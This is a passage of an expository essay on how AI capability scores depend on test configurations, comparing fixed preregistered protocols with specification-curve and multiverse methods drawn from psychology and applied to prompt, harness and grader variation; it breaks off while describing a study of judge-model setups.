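# Reporting AI capability scores across many test configurations instead of one fixed protocol

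## Why one model gets many scores, and what a fixed protocol does about it

Developers, governments and independent testers measure what an AI model can do by setting it tasks and counting the ones it solves. The score depends on both the model and the tester's settings, such as the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the amount of text the model can write and the number of attempts. Some scores are compared with a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires action, such as stronger safeguards before release. A tester who can choose the settings therefore has some influence over whether a model's score reaches the threshold.

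*SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding security flaws in software, gives a modest example. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max passed 55.0% of trials with feedback and 50.0% without it (open loop). Suppose Alibaba had promised extra safeguards for any model that passes more than half of such trials. The promise would apply at 55.0% but not at 50.0%, so whether the model required safeguards would depend on which score Alibaba used.

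The score with feedback roughly reflects the position of an attacker who can run the target program and watch what happens, while the open-loop score arguably comes closer to what the model can work out on its own. Both numbers also depend on other choices. *SWE-Test* excludes trials with an empty score from its pass rates. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark of 250 tasks, counts an attempt as a failure if the model's provider declines the request, for example because a safety filter blocked it. That rule makes sense for estimating what the public can do with the product, but much less sense for estimating what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model and no filter.

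### Specifications, grids and forking paths

Elicitation is work done after training to bring out what a model can do, by prompting, tools, extra compute or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Much of it goes into the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. *CWE-bench* runs its eleven models inside commercial and open coding harnesses and acknowledges that the scores reflect model and harness together. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points by changing only the harness. The effect was much smaller in *ExploitBench* (2026), which tests how far models get towards a working attack on 41 software bugs. A different harness gained OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one extra "flag", the benchmark's unit of progress, which was far less than the gap between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's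 stronger Mythos Preview. Evaluators can't tell how much the harness affects their own results until they have tried more than one.

A specification is one complete configuration of a test, with every setting fixed. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m as a chain of functions:

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

Here D is the set of tasks, P turns them into prompts, I is the procedure for running the model, E extracts and marks the answers, and A combines the marks into one number. The model appears only once in that expression, and the tester chooses everything else. Berriche and colleagues break the last four steps down into nine settings. Even two reasonable options per setting would give 2⁹, or 512, specifications. A set of specifications formed by crossing options this way is called a grid, and each specification with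 its score is a cell.

Many possible specifications are broken and should be left out of a grid. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found that one, RedSage-Bench, cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its output was cut off before it reached an answer. Fixing this raised its score by 85.9 percentage points. Other choices are harder to dismiss. A tester can mark a multiple-choice question by reading off the probability that the model assigns to each option, or by marking an answer that the model writes. Berriche and colleagues treat both methods as defensible, but the choice between them changed the scores of eight of the ten models, by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9.

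A tester who can choose among specifications and publish one score can shift that score by several points through selection alone. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 50% under each of ten equally good specifications, and the tester runs each on a fresh draw of 100 tasks. Chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of five percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100). The highest of the ten is, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the true rate. Without making up any data, a tester who publishes only the best result will typically report about 58%, and one who publishes only the worst will typically report about 42%. The tester can shift the score even further when the model really does perform better under some specifications than others.

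Psychologists call this room for choice "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning the choices a researcher can make in collecting and analysing data without telling the reader. It can bias results even when nobody is seeking a particular one. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the phrase "garden of forking paths" for a subtler case, in which a researcher runs only one analysis but chooses it based on the data, and would have chosen another had the data been different. Debugging involves similar choices. A tester who sees a score near zero looks for a fault, and in the line-break case there was one. A tester who sees roughly the score she expected probably won't look, so a fault that lowers the score by ten points can go unnoticed for years. The published score is therefore biased towards what the tester expected, even though each step was reasonable.

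### The plan and the second try

A fixed protocol removes these choices by requiring testers to name one specification before the test and report only its score. Preregistration, which means recording a study's plan, with a date, before collecting data, lets outsiders check that the testers followed it. Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a preregistration scheme for AI evaluations, testers submit their protocol to a time-stamped repository before running pilots and then the full experiment. If a pilot reveals problems, they may adjust the protocol as long as they document every change.

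A date stamp proves when a tester chose the settings, but it is no evidence that she chose them well. Someone who wants a low score can preregister a weak prompt and a short time limit, then follow the plan exactly. Someone who has already run the test privately can preregister whatever settings worked. Outside review of the plan might catch some of this bad faith. The conflict with elicitation is harder to deal with because it arises among testers who are all trying to do the job properly.

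People who read a test of dangerous abilities want to know what the model could do for a skilled user, and a first attempt at a configuration seldom shows this. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, set out guidelines for producing a score that represents what the model could likely do after a plausible amount of further enhancement. One reason it gives is that people who misuse a model may also fine-tune it or prompt it differently. Testers following the guidelines improve their setup on one suite of tasks and take the score from another. METR's *autonomy evals guide* goes further and describes correcting easily fixable failures during the test itself as a strength of the protocol, though it acknowledges that this can take a lot of labour.

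A strict fixed protocol forbids testers from repairing the setup after seeing the results. An agent might fail thirty tasks because it gets the format of one command wrong each time, and the fixed protocol would record thirty failures. A METR-style tester would repair the instruction, run the tasks again and perhaps find that the model can do twenty of them. The second result is more informative for anyone asking about danger, but it depends on a decision the tester made after seeing the data. Members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, write in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would get the model through more tasks.

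Official guidance for AI testers supports both planning tests in advance and adjusting them along the way. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside testers. The Network calls preregistration best practice in the glossary and describes a demanding form of it, in which testers document, review and approve their experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they begin work with the model. In the chapter on running tests, it calls elicitation "fundamentally an experimental process", in which testers keep adjusting prompts and settings to get a better measurement.

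Testers can satisfy both by tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another. The Network recommends three sets with no task in common. Testers use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks to try things by hand and read what the model does. They use a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, to compare prompts and settings. The evaluation set, the remaining 20–30%, stays unseen until tuning is over, and testers report only the score from this set. The Network describes failure to separate tuning data from reporting data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb, since the absolute number of tasks available for tuning is usually what matters.

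The split keeps a prompt that happens to suit the tuning tasks from getting credit for it, because the final score comes from tasks that the tester has never looked at. But scoring fewer tasks makes the result less precise. For a model with a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is five points on 100 tasks and ten points on an evaluation set of 25, where the usual 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%. This is a problem for tests of dangerous skills, which are expensive to build and often small. The rule would leave between eight and twelve of the 41 bugs in *ExploitBench* for the final score. The Network's guidance does not cover agentic tests, in which a model works with tools over many steps, though the Network expects many of the practices to carry over.

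Separate task sets also don't settle how hard a tester should try. A team can preregister the split, the tuning method and the hours it will spend, but this fixes the procedure and leaves the specification open. Two teams that follow the same procedure may well end up with different prompts and scores because one is better at tuning. A reader of either report can't tell how much of the score reflects the team's skill and how much reflects the model's capability.

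Another of the Network's rules helps more here. Testers should keep clear records of which settings they tried, which they discarded, why they settled on the final ones, and how each change affected the results. A reader with that record can at least see the choices the tester made. But because the tester chose each setting in response to the last, the record may not cover the range of possible settings well, and could include twelve prompts but only one scaffold.

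The UK institute, AISI, cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and concedes that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. In the protocol's checklist, AISI asks researchers to establish a baseline, decide on a type of analysis, run a pilot study and avoid leaking test data into tuning. Researchers are also asked to fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, though a plan written in advance can hardly define when those techniques are exhausted. They report both successful and failed attempts to improve the score, in a consistent format, so that colleagues don't have to repeat them. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the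 craft as evolving norms, which seems honest but means that outsiders can't audit them like a protocol.

Even a test without open-ended tuning can depart from its plan. Starace preregistered the comparison of scaffolds with reasoning mode switched on for every model that has one. Pilot runs showed that the cost of reasoning varied unpredictably between providers, so Starace switched it off for all of them. One scaffold also kept a different set of tools than planned. Starace lists these departures in the paper so readers can judge how much they matter, and preregistration can do little more than this in a field where the software changes every few weeks.

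### How much testers disclose

All of this presumes that readers know the settings behind a score, and mostly they don't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public records covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results, and checked whether each came with the minimum that a second tester would need to run it again. For ordinary benchmarks, that minimum was just two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. Even so, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one required item, and 93.9% lacked the temperature. For agentic benchmarks, the minimum also covered the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits, but no record included the plan or the limits.

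On 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both developers and outsiders had published results, the developers' reports filled in none of the basic fields and the outsiders' reports filled in 16.6% on average. Readers can rarely compare sources, because 98.2% of all pairings have only one. Where several organisations reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold. Some of these differences are presumably sampling noise, which the threshold doesn't account for.

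Reuel and colleagues worked from repositories and leaderboards, so they may have counted a setting as missing when a developer mentioned it only in an appendix. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) avoids that weakness by auditing academic papers. It identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and used a language model to extract the settings from the 4,766 whose full text could be obtained in readable form. Prompting strategy was the best-reported item, at 71.9%. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. Of the 3,052 papers that could be assessed on every applicable setting, 36 (1.18%) disclosed them all. That share rose from 0.60% for papers published in 2023 to 3.00%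 for those from the first months of 2026.

Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know whether the missing details would have changed any paper's result. Better disclosure would let someone rerun the test to find out. But it would still cover only the specification the tester kept, while the forking-paths problem comes from the ones she dropped.

The alternative is to declare a set of defensible test configurations before the test, run all of them and publish every score. Psychologists already do this with their statistical analyses, and they plot the results in order of size on a chart called a specification curve.

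## Specification curves in psychology: the hurricane-names study and the dispute over method

Andrew Gelman, who helped coin the phrase "garden of forking paths", also helped develop a response to the problem, called multiverse analysis. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel re-examined a published claim that women's fertility affects their political attitudes, and that the effect depends on whether they are in a relationship. The original researchers had to decide which women to count as fertile and which to count as single. Steegen and colleagues collected alternatives from the same researchers' earlier papers, repeated the analysis on every data set those choices could produce, and reported all the p-values. (A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect.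 Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.)

Their multiverse analyses covered between 120 and 210 specifications, and they expected most others to be smaller. But Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026) point out in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* that later analyses have included thousands or even billions, partly because analysts began to vary the statistical model as well as the preparation of the data.

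In 1983 the economist Edward Leamer proposed running a regression with every possible combination of control variables and calling a relationship robust only if it was significant in all of them, so one poor specification could disqualify a finding. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) set out a less strict procedure with three steps, which the 2020 journal version kept. The analyst lists the reasonable specifications, runs them all and plots the results, and then tests whether the results as a whole are consistent with no effect.

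### The hurricane names

Simonsohn and colleagues consider a specification reasonable if it fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another on the list. For example, the logarithms of x + 1 and x + 1.1 are so similar that only one should be included. The aim is to reduce the influence of arbitrary choices, not of those made for good reasons, so analysts should leave out any specification they believe is wrong, even if other people use it.

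Their main example was a 2014 paper by Jung and colleagues, which reported that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. The theory was that a feminine name makes a storm seem less threatening, so people take fewer precautions. The journal, PNAS, later published four critical letters proposing other specifications that made the effect go away.

Simonsohn and colleagues identified five decisions behind the result: which storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name, what kind of regression to run, what form the effect should take, and what else to control for. Jung and colleagues left out the two deadliest storms, Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416), and analyzed the remaining 92. They asked nine people to rate the femininity of the names from 1 to 11, and tested whether names mattered more in storms that did more damage. Those choices are all defensible, but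 so are keeping Katrina in, sorting the names into male and female, and testing for an effect of the same size in every storm.

In the supplement to *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson give a reason for including or excluding each option. They include a simple effect of the name because Jung and colleagues' stated hypothesis was that feminine names lead to more deaths, with no mention of damage. They exclude a type of regression designed for data with many zeros, partly because only about 10% of the hurricanes killed nobody. They also note that Jung and colleagues decided to drop Katrina and Audrey after running the analysis with them included, which is the kind of choice Gelman and Loken describe in their work on forking paths.

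Combining the options gave 1,728 specifications. On the curve, each estimate is a dot, and marks underneath show which options produced it. The estimates ranged from one fewer death for a feminine name to 12 more. Of these estimates, 1,704 (98.6%) were in the direction Jung and colleagues had predicted, but only 37 (2.1%) were statistically significant. A researcher who wanted to report that feminine names save lives could have chosen from about twenty specifications. The chart shows that those specifications depend on an unusual combination of choices, such as ignoring the year of the storm while using the logarithm of the damage.

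The curve also lets readers judge the finding without settling the argument in the letters. Jung and colleagues and their critics disagreed, perhaps legitimately, about which storms to include and how to handle damage. But even with the original storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice makes the effect non-significant.

### Shuffling the names

Agreement of 98.6% on the direction of an effect is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the specifications use nearly the same storms and so tend to agree whether or not the effect is real. If a few deadly hurricanes happened to have feminine names, almost every specification would pick up the same coincidence. This overlap also makes it hard to calculate with a standard formula how much agreement to expect by chance.

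Simonsohn and colleagues shuffled the data to estimate how many specifications would be significant if names made no difference. They randomly reassigned the hurricane names among the storms and left everything else unchanged, so any remaining link between names and deaths was a coincidence. They did this 500 times and ran all 1,728 specifications each time, for a total of 864,000 regressions. The real data had produced 37 significant specifications, and 425 of the 500 shuffles produced at least that many, so the real result was not unusual. The joint p-value is 425/500, or 0.85. The test assumes only that any hurricane could have received any of the names.

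They also tested two findings from a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who applied for real jobs with invented CVs. Some CVs had distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal, and others had names such as Emily and Greg. Two kinds of regression, three samples (men, women and both) and fifteen measures of CV quality made 90 specifications. The table gives three summaries of each curve, each with its own p-value from the shuffles.

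| Finding | Median estimate | In the predicted direction | In the predicted direction and significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes with feminine names kill more people | 1.63 more deaths (p = 0.459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = 0.156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = 0.850) |
| Applicants with Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points fewer (p < 0.002) | 90 of 90 (p = 0.125) | 85 of 90 (p < 0.002) |
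| Applicants with Black names gain less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points less (p = 0.030) | 79 of 90 (p = 0.130) | 13 of 90 (p = 0.162) |

The callback finding is robust, the hurricane finding isn't, and the CV finding is in between, with only one of its three tests significant. For callbacks, all 90 specifications agreed on the direction, but the p-value for that agreement is 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. It is that high because about a quarter of the shuffled data sets also produced 90 out of 90, and the calculation counts ties as half. Readers can therefore learn very little from the number of specifications that agree until they know how many would agree by chance.

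The joint test can also remain reliable with some faulty specifications. In a simulation in the 2020 supplement, Simonsohn and colleagues applied a regression that didn't suit the data to five measures with no real effect. Each regression gave a false positive more than 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The joint test on all five had a false-positive rate at or just above 5%, because the resampled data, which contain no effect, go through the same unsuitable regressions and produce the same excess of significant results.

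In the 2015 preprint, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest that researchers could preregister the whole curve. An ordinary preregistration names one valid analysis. If other valid analyses would lead to a different conclusion, the researcher has blindly committed to one conclusion, and nobody learns that it depended on the choice of analysis. A preregistered curve still records the plan in advance, and it also shows how the conclusion varies with that choice. They admit that experts will list different specifications, and that an analyst will always think of another good one after finishing. They argue that it's harder to select whole families of results without being noticed than to select a single result.

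### Specifications that answer different questions

Two careful teams can get different answers from this method. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three large data sets and concluded that any association between teenagers' digital technology use and their well-being was small. In 2022, Twenge and colleagues ran their own curve on the same data and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

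Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, side with the critics of the 2019 result. The association was close to zero for some technologies, such as television, and large for others, such as mobile phones, so a summary across all of them was small. A median makes sense only if the specifications are different ways of measuring the same thing. Rognon-Vael and Rossell prefer to test each combination of technology and outcome separately and to control the share of false positives among the results they declare significant. This reduces statistical power, so real effects can go undetected in small samples. In their own analysis of technology use and teenagers' mental health, they found that internet and social media use were associated with depression, low self-esteem and problems with peers.

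Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) give the most detailed version of this objection in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. Specifications may differ in how well they measure something, which effect they estimate, or how precisely they estimate it. Orben and Przybylski's curve included more than 15,000 shortened versions of well-being questionnaires. One of the full questionnaires has 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, where 1 means no random error. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from it has a reliability of about 0.14, and unreliable measures make real associations look weaker.

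Crossing every option with every other also multiplies the poor ones. Suppose an analyst faces five decisions, each with two options, one clearly better. Crossing them gives 32 specifications, and only one makes the better choice every time. With three options per decision, only one in 243 makes the best choice every time. As the set grows, it looks more authoritative, but a smaller share of it is worth reading.

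Del Giudice and Gangestad demonstrate the problem with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation has a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They crossed 19 ways of measuring inflammation with 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median of the 1,216 estimates was 0.01, and only 27% were significant, some of them in the wrong direction. Much of the error came from controlling for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in the simulation. Among people who are equally tired, those with less inflammation therefore tend to be more depressed, which hides the true effect. Half of the 16 sets of control variables included fatigue, so half of the specifications contained this mistake.

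Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting the decisions before running any analysis. If there is good reason to think the options are equivalent (Type E), they can share a grid. If one option is better (Type N), the analyst should use that one. If nobody knows which is true (Type U), the analyst should run separate grids and treat the results as exploratory. In the simulated study, this left two small grids, one with fatigue as a control and one without. Each crossed two combined measures of inflammation with three rules for outliers, giving six specifications per grid. An analyst could abuse the sorting to get the answer she wants, but she must publish a reason for every decision, which readers can then dispute.

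Simonsohn and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2015, when they warned that an effect often means something different with and without a given control variable, and that their method was meant for arbitrary choices about measurement. But deciding which choices are arbitrary is the hard part, and it takes the same expert judgement as the original analysis. Jessica Hullman (2026), in a blog post about her paper with Rohrer and Gelman, sees no reason to expect researchers to agree more easily on a whole multiverse than on a single analysis.

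Rohrer and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the estimand, the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. If the specifications have different estimands, the spread of results reflects both uncertainty about the answer and vagueness about the question. They cite the sociologist Katrin Auspurg, who reanalysed a set of multiverses that had appeared to show great variability in political science. Once she fixed a clear estimand, many of the models were no longer justified, and those models had produced much of the spread.

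Rohrer and colleagues also warn against reading the share of specifications that agree as the probability that a result is true, a mistake known as the "illusion of probability". Suppose five of ten specifications support a claim, and the analyst replaces one of those five with six slightly different versions that also support it. Ten of fifteen specifications now support the claim, so the share has risen from 50% to 67% without any new evidence. A simple count also gives every specification the same weight, though some may be much more likely to be right than others. The alternative is to treat every result from a justified specification as possible. Rohrer and colleagues concede that few readers will find this satisfying, since it rarely leads to a clear conclusion.

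The joint test avoids this mistake because the shuffled data go through the same specifications, including near-duplicates, so repetition inflates the real and shuffled counts alike. But the test only measures whether the results as a whole would be surprising if there were no effect. It can't recover a real effect hidden by unsuitable specifications, as in the inflammation example.

How much this matters depends on the analyst's aim. Rohrer and colleagues think a multiverse works well as criticism, where it can include analyses with different estimands as long as the original researchers might plausibly have run them. It can also persuade readers that a finding is solid if nearly all the results agree and the readers accept the list of analyses. Rohrer and colleagues are much more doubtful about using it to find the right answer when nobody knows how to analyse the data, but they don't want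 researchers to give it up. They compare it to the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, which ignores measurement error and missing responses but still gives a useful baseline.

### AI analysts

The labor required used to limit these exercises. One finance project, in which 164 teams tested the same hypotheses on the same data, took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a version of it with 150 AI agents for $1,558. They then built a system in which one agent lists the choices behind a published paper, another rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the rest and a fourth checks the work. The system produced 1,755 estimates for ten published papers, at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The direction of the published effects mostly held up, but their statistical significance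 often didn't. In three papers, the screening agent rejected the choice behind the headline result.

When analyses take little effort to run, it is also easier to get a particular answer. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three data sets, each with one hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and let the agents choose the rest of the analysis. The researchers varied the underlying model and the instructions, which ranged from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the agent to look for support. A separate AI auditor passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%) as methodologically sound. Depending on the data set, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most encouraging instructions than under the most sceptical ones.

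The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the most encouraging instructions and 21% of those with the most sceptical, but the instructions still shifted the results among the runs it passed. Checking each analysis for errors is not enough, because someone can generate hundreds of sound analyses and publish only the convenient ones. Bertran and colleagues want researchers who use AI analysts to report the full range of results and to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

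### From old data to new model runs

Each configuration costs more to run in a capability test than in a data analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues could run 864,000 regressions because the data already existed. A tester who changes the prompt, the scaffold or the token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write on a task) has to run the model on the tasks again. She can reuse saved output only when she changes the last steps in Berriche and colleagues' chain, which are marking the answers and combining the marks.

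New runs also add random variation. The hurricane specifications all drew on one set of storms, so any difference between two estimates came from the analyst's choices. If a model has a true pass rate of 50% under each of two specifications, and the tester runs each on a separate set of 100 tasks, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points. Using the same tasks for both would reduce this variation but not eliminate it, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

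Zero is also no longer the natural null hypothesis. People rarely need a test to tell them that a leading model can do something. They usually want to know whether it has reached a capability threshold. Shuffling shows what hurricane data look like when names have no effect, but it can't show what scores to expect from a model just below a threshold. Shuffling could still help to compare two models. If they are equally capable, it shouldn't matter which result on a task belongs to which model, so a tester could swap the labels at random, task by task, and recalculate the whole grid each time.

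The warnings about equivalence and estimands apply almost unchanged to AI capability scores. A grid of test configurations can include two competent wordings of the same instruction, but it probably shouldn't combine runs with and without the provider's safety filter, because a median across both would describe neither the filtered public product nor an unfiltered stolen copy.

The largest change in applying specification curves to AI is that, in a test of dangerous abilities, the highest score may matter most. An attacker can use whichever setup works best. In the hurricane study, by contrast, the highest estimate (12 extra deaths) was one of the least believable. Suppose a model passes 20% of tasks in nine setups and 70% in a tenth. The median is 20%, but anyone who finds the tenth setup has a model that passes 70%.

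*Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) describes a method that tests whether an effect is present in at least one plausible specification, correcting for how many specifications the analyst tried. Capability testers would need a similar correction, since the highest score among several equally good configurations is partly luck. The simplest fix is to rerun the top-scoring configuration on tasks held out until then and report that score next to the rest of the grid.

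## Prompt grids: the same model under many wordings, sampling settings and graders

Some social scientists now use language models in place of survey respondents. They give a model a persona, such as a retired Republican from Ohio, and treat its replies as if they came from a voter. The researcher can choose among many settings. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* (Crainic, Yee and Koh, 2026) applies specification curve analysis to this practice, using three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Simulated opinions are very different from dangerous capabilities, but the paper's method for finding which settings matter would work on any grid of scores.

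### Dividing up the variance

Crainic and colleagues crossed six factors: the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the register of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the question), the temperature and the number of worked examples. The grid has 2,592 cells across six models, and the analysis apparently uses 600 specifications.

They compared the choices using eta-squared (η²), which is the share of the total variance in the results that goes with one choice. For question framing, the formula is

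η² = Σ n_f (m_f − m)² / Σ (y − m)²

Here y is a single result, m is the mean of all the results, and m_f is the mean of the n_f results under framing f. Suppose two models each take a test under two wordings. Model A scores 40 and 50, and model B scores 60 and 70. The overall mean is 55, and the squared distances from it sum to 500. The difference between the models accounts for 400 of this total and the difference between the wordings for 100, so η² is 0.8 for the model and 0.2 for the wording.

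Now suppose model B scores 70 under the first wording and 60 under the second. Both wordings average 55, so η² for wording falls to zero, even though switching the wording still changes each model's score by ten points. The remaining 0.2 of the variance comes from the interaction between model and wording, which a tester who looks only at the η² of each setting would miss.

On the gun control question, framing had the largest η² (0.160), followed by the model (0.065). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). On the other two questions, the model mattered most. A researcher who had tried only the gun control question might have spent the rest of the budget on rewording. Even on that question, the six choices individually can explain at most 48.5% of the variance (0.160 plus five times 0.065). The rest must come from other sources, such as interactions and random variation.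 The shares also depend on what the researcher puts in the grid. Adding a very unusual seventh model would raise the model's share and lower framing's share, even if the first six models responded to framing exactly as before.

The partisan difference was robust. Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and 83% on the third, compared with a threshold of about 49% derived from shuffled data. But on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as among real voters.

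The exaggeration was visible only because the ANES had asked real people the same questions. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities has no such record of what the model can do. If every scaffold in the grid is weak, all the scores will be too low, and their close agreement will look reassuring.

Even when there are real answers to compare against, the best configuration depends on what is being estimated. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared 252 configurations with 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. Configurations that ranked the participants accurately often did badly at reproducing the spread of their answers or the correlation between the questionnaires.

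### Questions with right answers

Researchers had already tried many prompts on ordinary benchmarks. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, used a language model to paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks and then removed the faulty versions by hand, which left an average of 240 wordings per task on one benchmark and 175 on another. The full study covered 20 models, 39 tasks (including 14 that already had human-written paraphrases) and about 6.5 million instances. Rewording the instruction made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

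The same edit also affected models differently. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On another task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Those two paraphrases produced the most different rankings out of thousands of possible pairs, and each was tested on only 100 examples, so some of the drop is probably due to chance.

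Mizrahi and colleagues recommend different summaries for different readers. Someone developing a model may want to know how robust it is to changes in wording. Someone building a product around it will tune the prompt anyway, so the top score is more useful. The choice of summary affects how models compare. On one benchmark, models based on LLaMA had top scores matching those of models based on T5, but their average was lower because they did badly on many wordings. Someone trying to misuse a model is in much the same position as the product builder.

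*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, varies more than a prompt's wording. It crosses 13 phrasings with six ways of labelling the answer options, seven ways of separating them, six orders for listing them, and the presence or absence of five worked examples, which makes 6,552 versions of each question. The team tested five small open models on these versions of 100 questions from each of 78 data sets, and published more than 250 million outputs. Accuracy varied widely with the prompt for every model. The most extreme case was OLMo on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where its scores ranged from 1% to 99%.

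HellaSwag questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%, and ignorance alone doesn't explain a score of 1%. The model may instead prefer a certain answer position. *DOVE* includes an order that lists the correct answer first. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% there without knowing anything, and zero if the correct answer always came last. Such orders can reveal position bias, but they aren't defensible ways to measure common sense. A grid meant for reporting capability should shuffle the options, because otherwise the range of scores will mostly reflect the grid's worst cells.

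The effect of one setting looks smaller once the others are averaged out. Phrasing alone changed Mistral's accuracy by 8%. Worked examples consistently reduced the spread, though ranges of more than 20% remained on several data sets. A model failed some questions under every version of the prompt, which is much better evidence of inability than a single failure.

Habba and colleagues also simulated a tester who can afford to sample only part of the grid and wants a good prompt. Choosing the best-performing value of each setting separately worked better than taking the prompt with the highest observed score. The second method became reliable only after tens of millions of samples, because with fewer the winner was too often a lucky one. (Statistical methods such as PromptEval try to recover the whole spread from far fewer runs.)

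### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. A model may write "fifty years" for one prompt and "50 years" for another. A scorer that looks for matching words will give the two answers different marks, although they mean the same thing. The tester then concludes that the prompt changed the model's performance.

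To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by another language model, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the answers matched. With the usual scoring by option probabilities, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

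The judge also made rankings more consistent, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models on ARC-Challenge, where 1 means an identical order. It cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2 from 14 points to about two, so newer models being less sensitive to prompt wording can't explain the improvement. On a mathematics benchmark whose automatic scorer recognises equivalent expressions, scores were already stable without a judge.

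The objection seems right about much of the earlier evidence. Mizrahi and colleagues scored their BIG-bench tasks by exact string matching, which they call somewhat strict. The objection applies less directly to *DOVE*, where the scorer accepted whichever option was most similar to the model's output. Hua and colleagues also kept the answer options in the same order across the 12 templates, so they did not test whether models favor the first or last position.

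Some sensitivity to wording remained even with better marking. Human annotators marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and 73% of questions got the same mark under every template. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, only 52% did. Average scores hid this variation because gains on some questions offset losses on others. The ranking of the four open models on GPQA was also still unstable under the judge, with an average correlation of 0.50. For a capability threshold, hard questions are the main concern, because a test that a model easily passes or clearly fails under any prompt would leave little room for dispute.

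Hua and colleagues tried to rule out random variation by having each model always choose its most probable next word. They didn't report how many marks would change if they ran the same template twice, so it is hard to tell how many of the changes on GPQA came from the wording.

### Varying the judge

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) measured this kind of repeat variation in the judge. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge model picks the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. Yorke kept 500 pairs of answers fixed and changed only the instructions to the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

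Yorke tested the judge in eight setups, one for each combination of three choices with two options each. The judge used either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only a label. It either got no description of the task or was told that the task was coding assistance. Yorke ran every setup at least twice, at temperature zero and on a fixed version of the model, and recorded each verdict as a win, tie or loss.

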